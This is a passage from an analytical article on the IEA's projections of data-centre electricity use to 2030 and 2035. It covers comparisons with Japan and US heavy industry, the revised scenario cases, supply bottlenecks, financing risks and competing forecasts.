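- paper, pulp and printing

The group excludes carmakers, machinery manufacturers, food processors, textile mills, mines and construction companies. It also excludes oil refineries, which the IEA counts as part of the energy sector. The claim therefore doesn't mean that data centres will use more electricity than American manufacturing as a whole.

The comparison also leaves out the fuel that these industries burn. Cement kilns and many steelworks get most of their heat from coal or gas, and chemical companies also use oil and gas as raw materials. Comparing only electricity makes data centres look larger beside these industries than a comparison of total energy would.

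Neither the executive summary nor the press release gives the electricity use of the five branches. The projection implies that they will use less than 426 TWh in 2030 but doesn't show how much less, so a reader can't tell whether data centres would still overtake them if demand for AI turned out somewhat lower.

The press release introduces this comparison with the words "Driven by AI use", and the Taipei Times described the data processing as "mainly for AI". AI may well be the main reason that American data centres overtake these industries, since it drives so much of the growth, but it isn't necessarily the main use of their electricity. Worldwide, AI-focused data centres would use only about half of all data-centre electricity in 2030, although the American share could be higher.

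### Three per cent of the world, or one Japan

"Just under 3% of the world's electricity" and "slightly more than Japan" both describe 945 TWh. They agree because Japan uses about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts the world total at 28,600 TWh in 2025. The amount sounds negligible as a percentage but enormous as the consumption of one of the world's largest economies.

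The percentage is more useful for judging how much data centres matter to world electricity demand. The comparison with Japan better shows how much equipment is needed to supply them, since supplying a similar amount takes all of Japan's power stations and lines. The IEA still uses both on its topic page, *Artificial intelligence*, with the projection rounded to 950 TWh.

The comparison with Japan is also less alarming when set against growth in total electricity demand. Earlier in 2025, the IEA's *Growth in global electricity demand is set to accelerate* forecast that world demand would grow by more than Japan's annual consumption every year until 2027. The agency's 2026 forecast is for an average increase of about 1,100 TWh a year through 2030. At that rate, about ten months of growth in world demand would equal the projected consumption of all data centres in 2030.

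## How uncertain is the projection, and how has it held up since?

The comparisons with Japan and with American industry use the Base Case. *Energy and AI* also contains three sensitivity cases, which show how the total would change if the market for AI developed differently. The IEA revised all three in its April 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*.

### What the other cases assume

The IEA's Lift-Off Case assumes that people adopt AI faster than in the Base Case, and that industry and governments gradually clear shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to make money, and local constraints delay construction. The High Efficiency Case keeps the Base Case's demand for digital services but assumes smaller and more efficient models, with more AI running outside data centres on phones and other nearby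 devices. Part of the saving from running AI outside data centres is only an accounting effect, because the IEA doesn't count the electricity that phones use.

| Case | 2030, as of 2025 (TWh) | 2030, as of 2026 (TWh) | 2035, as of 2025 (TWh) | 2035, as of 2026 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | 1,719 | 1,637 |
| Base | 945 | 945 | 1,193 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | about 970 | 1,013 |
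| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | 707 | 942 |

The IEA calls the 2035 figures exploratory because growth becomes so uncertain by then, years after the industry's shipment forecasts end.

In the 2026 version of the High Efficiency case, the whole saving for 2030 comes from enterprise data centres. They use 107 TWh, compared with 213 TWh in the Base Case, while hyperscale and colocation sites use 28 TWh more. The case therefore depends heavily on businesses closing their own server rooms and moving the work to larger sites, although the IEA emphasises better AI models in its description.

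In 2025 the IEA also judged that about 20% of the capacity it expected data centres to add by 2030 was at risk of delay. The Base Case adds 129 GW, so about 26 GW was at risk, which would use nearly 110 TWh a year at the Base Case load factor. If all of it were delayed past 2030, and the Base Case doesn't already allow for some delay, data centres would use about 835 TWh that year, almost the same as in the revised Headwinds Case.

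### What happened in 2025

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. It considers this rise in line with its projections. World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the agency's press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the 2025 figure is itself an estimate from the shipment-based model. The four large operators that the IEA tracks, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, had not yet published their 2025 electricity use when it wrote the update. In 2024 they used a total of 110 TWh, 20% more than the year before, though the IEA had to infer Amazon's share from its water use. The model does at least agree with the company data for that year, since it estimates that electricity use by hyperscale and colocation data centres together grew by 19%.

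The regional figures for 2025 were less even. The table below compares each region's growth in 2025 with the average growth it now needs to reach the Base Case in 2030, both calculated from the IEA's annex.

| Region | 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | 2030 (TWh) | Growth needed per year, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 | 22% | 426 | 14% |
| China | 117 | 15% | 277 | 19% |
| Europe | 72 | 6% | 114 | 10% |
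| World | 485 | 17% | 945 | 14% |

Data-centre electricity use in the United States can grow considerably more slowly than it did in 2025 and still reach the Base Case, but China's has to grow faster. If both countries kept their 2025 pace, the United States would use about 615 TWh in 2030, nearly 190 TWh more than projected, and China would use about 45 TWh less than projected. The evidence on whether China's growth will speed up is mixed. The government registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2025, but senior officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment, and developers cancelled many projects.

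The IEA did not change either country's 2030 figures. Its 2030 figures for worldwide installed capacity and average PUE are also the same as in the 2025 report. A fresh run of the model with new shipment data would be unlikely to give such similar results, so the agency probably compared its old projection with the new evidence and decided to keep it.

### Why the range narrowed

The gap between the Lift-Off and Headwinds cases in 2030 narrowed from 595 TWh in the 2025 report to 175 TWh in the update. The IEA explains that shortages now limit how far growth can exceed the Base Case in the next few years, while strong investment makes an early slowdown less likely.

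The update describes the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases as "largely unchanged", except that they diverge from the Base Case somewhat later. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, where the Headwinds projection is a quarter higher than before for 2030 and a third higher for 2035. A box near the end of the update still gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, which matches the old cases, not the new ones.

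The change is easy to miss. In *The IEA Weighs in*, a peer reviewer of the 2025 report calls the lower Lift-Off Case the only significant revision. The reviewer also treats the update's 950 TWh for 2030 as a slight increase on 945 TWh, but 950 is 945 rounded.

The new range seems too narrow. It runs from 12% below the Base Case to 7% above it. A fair range for 2024 was proportionally wider, even though that year had already ended: about 345 to 440 TWh, or from 17% below the IEA's estimate to 6% above it. If consumption kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would reach about 1,045 TWh in 2030, above even the Lift-Off Case.

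The IEA's four cases are better understood as four versions of the AI market than as the limits of what could happen. They vary the number of servers and the efficiency of buildings, but hardly vary how heavily the equipment is used. The average load factor in 2030 is 48% in all four. Lowering it to 44% would cut the Base Case projection by about 80 TWh, and the data on how operators run their servers are too poor to rule that out.

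### Reasons to expect more

The most persuasive argument for a higher figure is technology companies' spending. Five large companies had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, the leading cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced a 75% increase, to $715 billion, most of it for data centres. That is more than the American energy sector invested in 2024.

The IEA estimates that its projected growth requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres worldwide from 2026 to 2030. If these companies kept spending $715 billion a year, they would spend nearly $3.6 trillion over the same period. Some of that would go to things other than data centres, and higher chip prices reduce what the money can buy. Even so, the Base Case appears to leave little room for their spending to keep growing after 2026.

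Requests for grid connections also suggest that the projection may be too low. In Texas, large electricity users were waiting to connect 63 GW in December 2024, and about three quarters of them were data centres. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 GW, more than twice the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. The Base Case projects 100 GW of data-centre capacity in the whole United States in 2030.

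AI agents are a less convincing reason to raise the projection, because it already depends on their growth. In slides from June 2026, the IEA says that investment and projected electricity use on this scale imply surging growth in new uses such as agents. If agents spread more slowly than the industry expects, simple text questions would use far too little electricity to make up the difference, and it is unclear what else would use all the new servers.

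### Chips, turbines and grid connections

The IEA's main reply to the case for a higher figure is that money can't quickly buy equipment that doesn't exist. The IEA gives these waiting times:

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connections | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| A new chip factory | About 2 years |

The waits for turbines and grid connections matter a great deal because the forecast ends in 2030. A turbine ordered in early 2026 would arrive in about 2031, and orders had already risen by 70% in 2025. Many of the Texas applicants would also have to wait until after 2030 if they faced the longer delays. Some developers plan to avoid the grid queue by generating power on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants could supply data centres by 2030, but these plants also need turbines.

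Memory chips have become the tightest constraint on server supply. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which needs three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. The shortage could last until at least late 2027. The war in the Middle East has also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and cannot easily replace.

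The memory shortage supports the IEA's position less firmly than the other bottlenecks do. Analysts think there is enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA describes this limit as broadly in line with the Base Case, but the Base Case adds only around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, before cooling. The memory limit would allow somewhat faster growth if operators could find buildings and power for the servers.

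### Reasons to expect less

A long queue of proposed projects is poor evidence of future demand. The IEA warns that only "a limited and uncertain share" of them may go ahead, and many grid operators now demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. Local opposition is also growing, and in the second quarter of 2025 it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

The Base Case still depends on many of these projects being built. It assumes that the capacity of hyperscale and colocation data centres doubles, from 85 GW in 2025 to 171 GW in 2030. The projects that companies had planned by early 2026 would "at least double" capacity if they were all built, so they don't clearly exceed what the Base Case requires, though developers can still propose more data centres that would open before 2030.

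Financing is the other weak point. The largest companies were set to use almost all the cash they generated in 2026 for capital spending, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, more than doubled in value between March and October 2025 but had lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. If lenders lose confidence, companies can cancel server orders much faster than utilities can cancel power lines.

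The IEA acknowledges this risk and includes it in its Headwinds case. It keeps the Base Case where it is because it thinks the project pipeline and investment boom roughly balance the financial and physical obstacles. This is a judgement, as the model can't show that these large opposing forces cancel out. I expect errors in either direction to be larger than the revised cases suggest.

History also gives some reason for caution. American data centres almost doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, which raised fears of runaway growth, according to an extract from the 2025 report on REGlobal. Growth then slowed from about 2007, but companies can't repeat the savings they made in those years by cutting waste.

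### The World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA may have raised its projection slightly in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026. *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) puts 2030 use at roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same rounded figure and describes it as double the current level.

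The Stated Policies Scenario covers the whole energy system and includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force (Evans 2026, *IEA*). Evans also reports that the main scenarios differ little from the previous year's.

Exactly 1,000 TWh would be 6% more than the Base Case and almost as much as the Lift-Off Case of seven months earlier. To reach it, consumption would have to grow by 15.6% a year from 2025, which is slower than it grew in 2025. But "roughly 1,000" could also be 950 TWh rounded up, so the press figure alone doesn't establish that the IEA raised its projection.

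### Other forecasts

Forecasts are comparable only when they cover the same year, region and equipment. In November 2025, the research firm Gartner published a closely comparable forecast that the world's data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030. This is 4% more than the IEA's figure, although Gartner starts from a lower estimate of 448 TWh for 2025. For 2035, the energy research firm BloombergNEF projected about 1,200 TWh in its *New Energy Outlook 2025*, almost the same as the IEA's Base Case.

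Forecasts for the United States differ more. In their 2024 report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Shehabi and colleagues projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. If use grows steadily between the IEA's figures for 2025 and 2030, it will reach about 330 TWh in 2028, near the bottom of that range. The laboratory has since halved its assumed utilisation for inference, so the top of the old range now looks less likely.

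The research group Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast in August 2025 that AI alone would need more than 50 GW of power capacity in the United States by 2030. At the IEA's load factor of 49% for the United States, 50 GW would use about 215 TWh a year. That is half of the 426 TWh that the IEA projects for all American data centres, so the two forecasts are compatible.

### The IEA's forecast for 2026

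The IEA's previous major forecast can soon be checked against actual use. *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together would use just over 800 TWh in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. Its executive summary emphasised the top of the range, warning that consumption could exceed 1,000 TWh, and compared that amount with Japan's electricity use. Fifteen months later, *Energy and AI* made the same comparison for 2030, this time without cryptocurrency.

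If data-centre consumption grows by 14 to 17% in 2026, it will reach about 560 TWh. Adding the 160 TWh that the IEA expected for cryptocurrency gives roughly 720 TWh. The central forecast would then be about 10% too high, and the highlighted figure of 1,000 TWh nearly 40% too high.

Much of the error in the central forecast comes from its starting point. Excluding cryptocurrency, the IEA expected data-centre electricity use to grow by about 83%, from 350 TWh in 2022 to 640 TWh in 2026. Its current estimates for 2020 and 2023 imply that data centres used about 325 TWh in 2022, so growth to 560 TWh would be about 72%.
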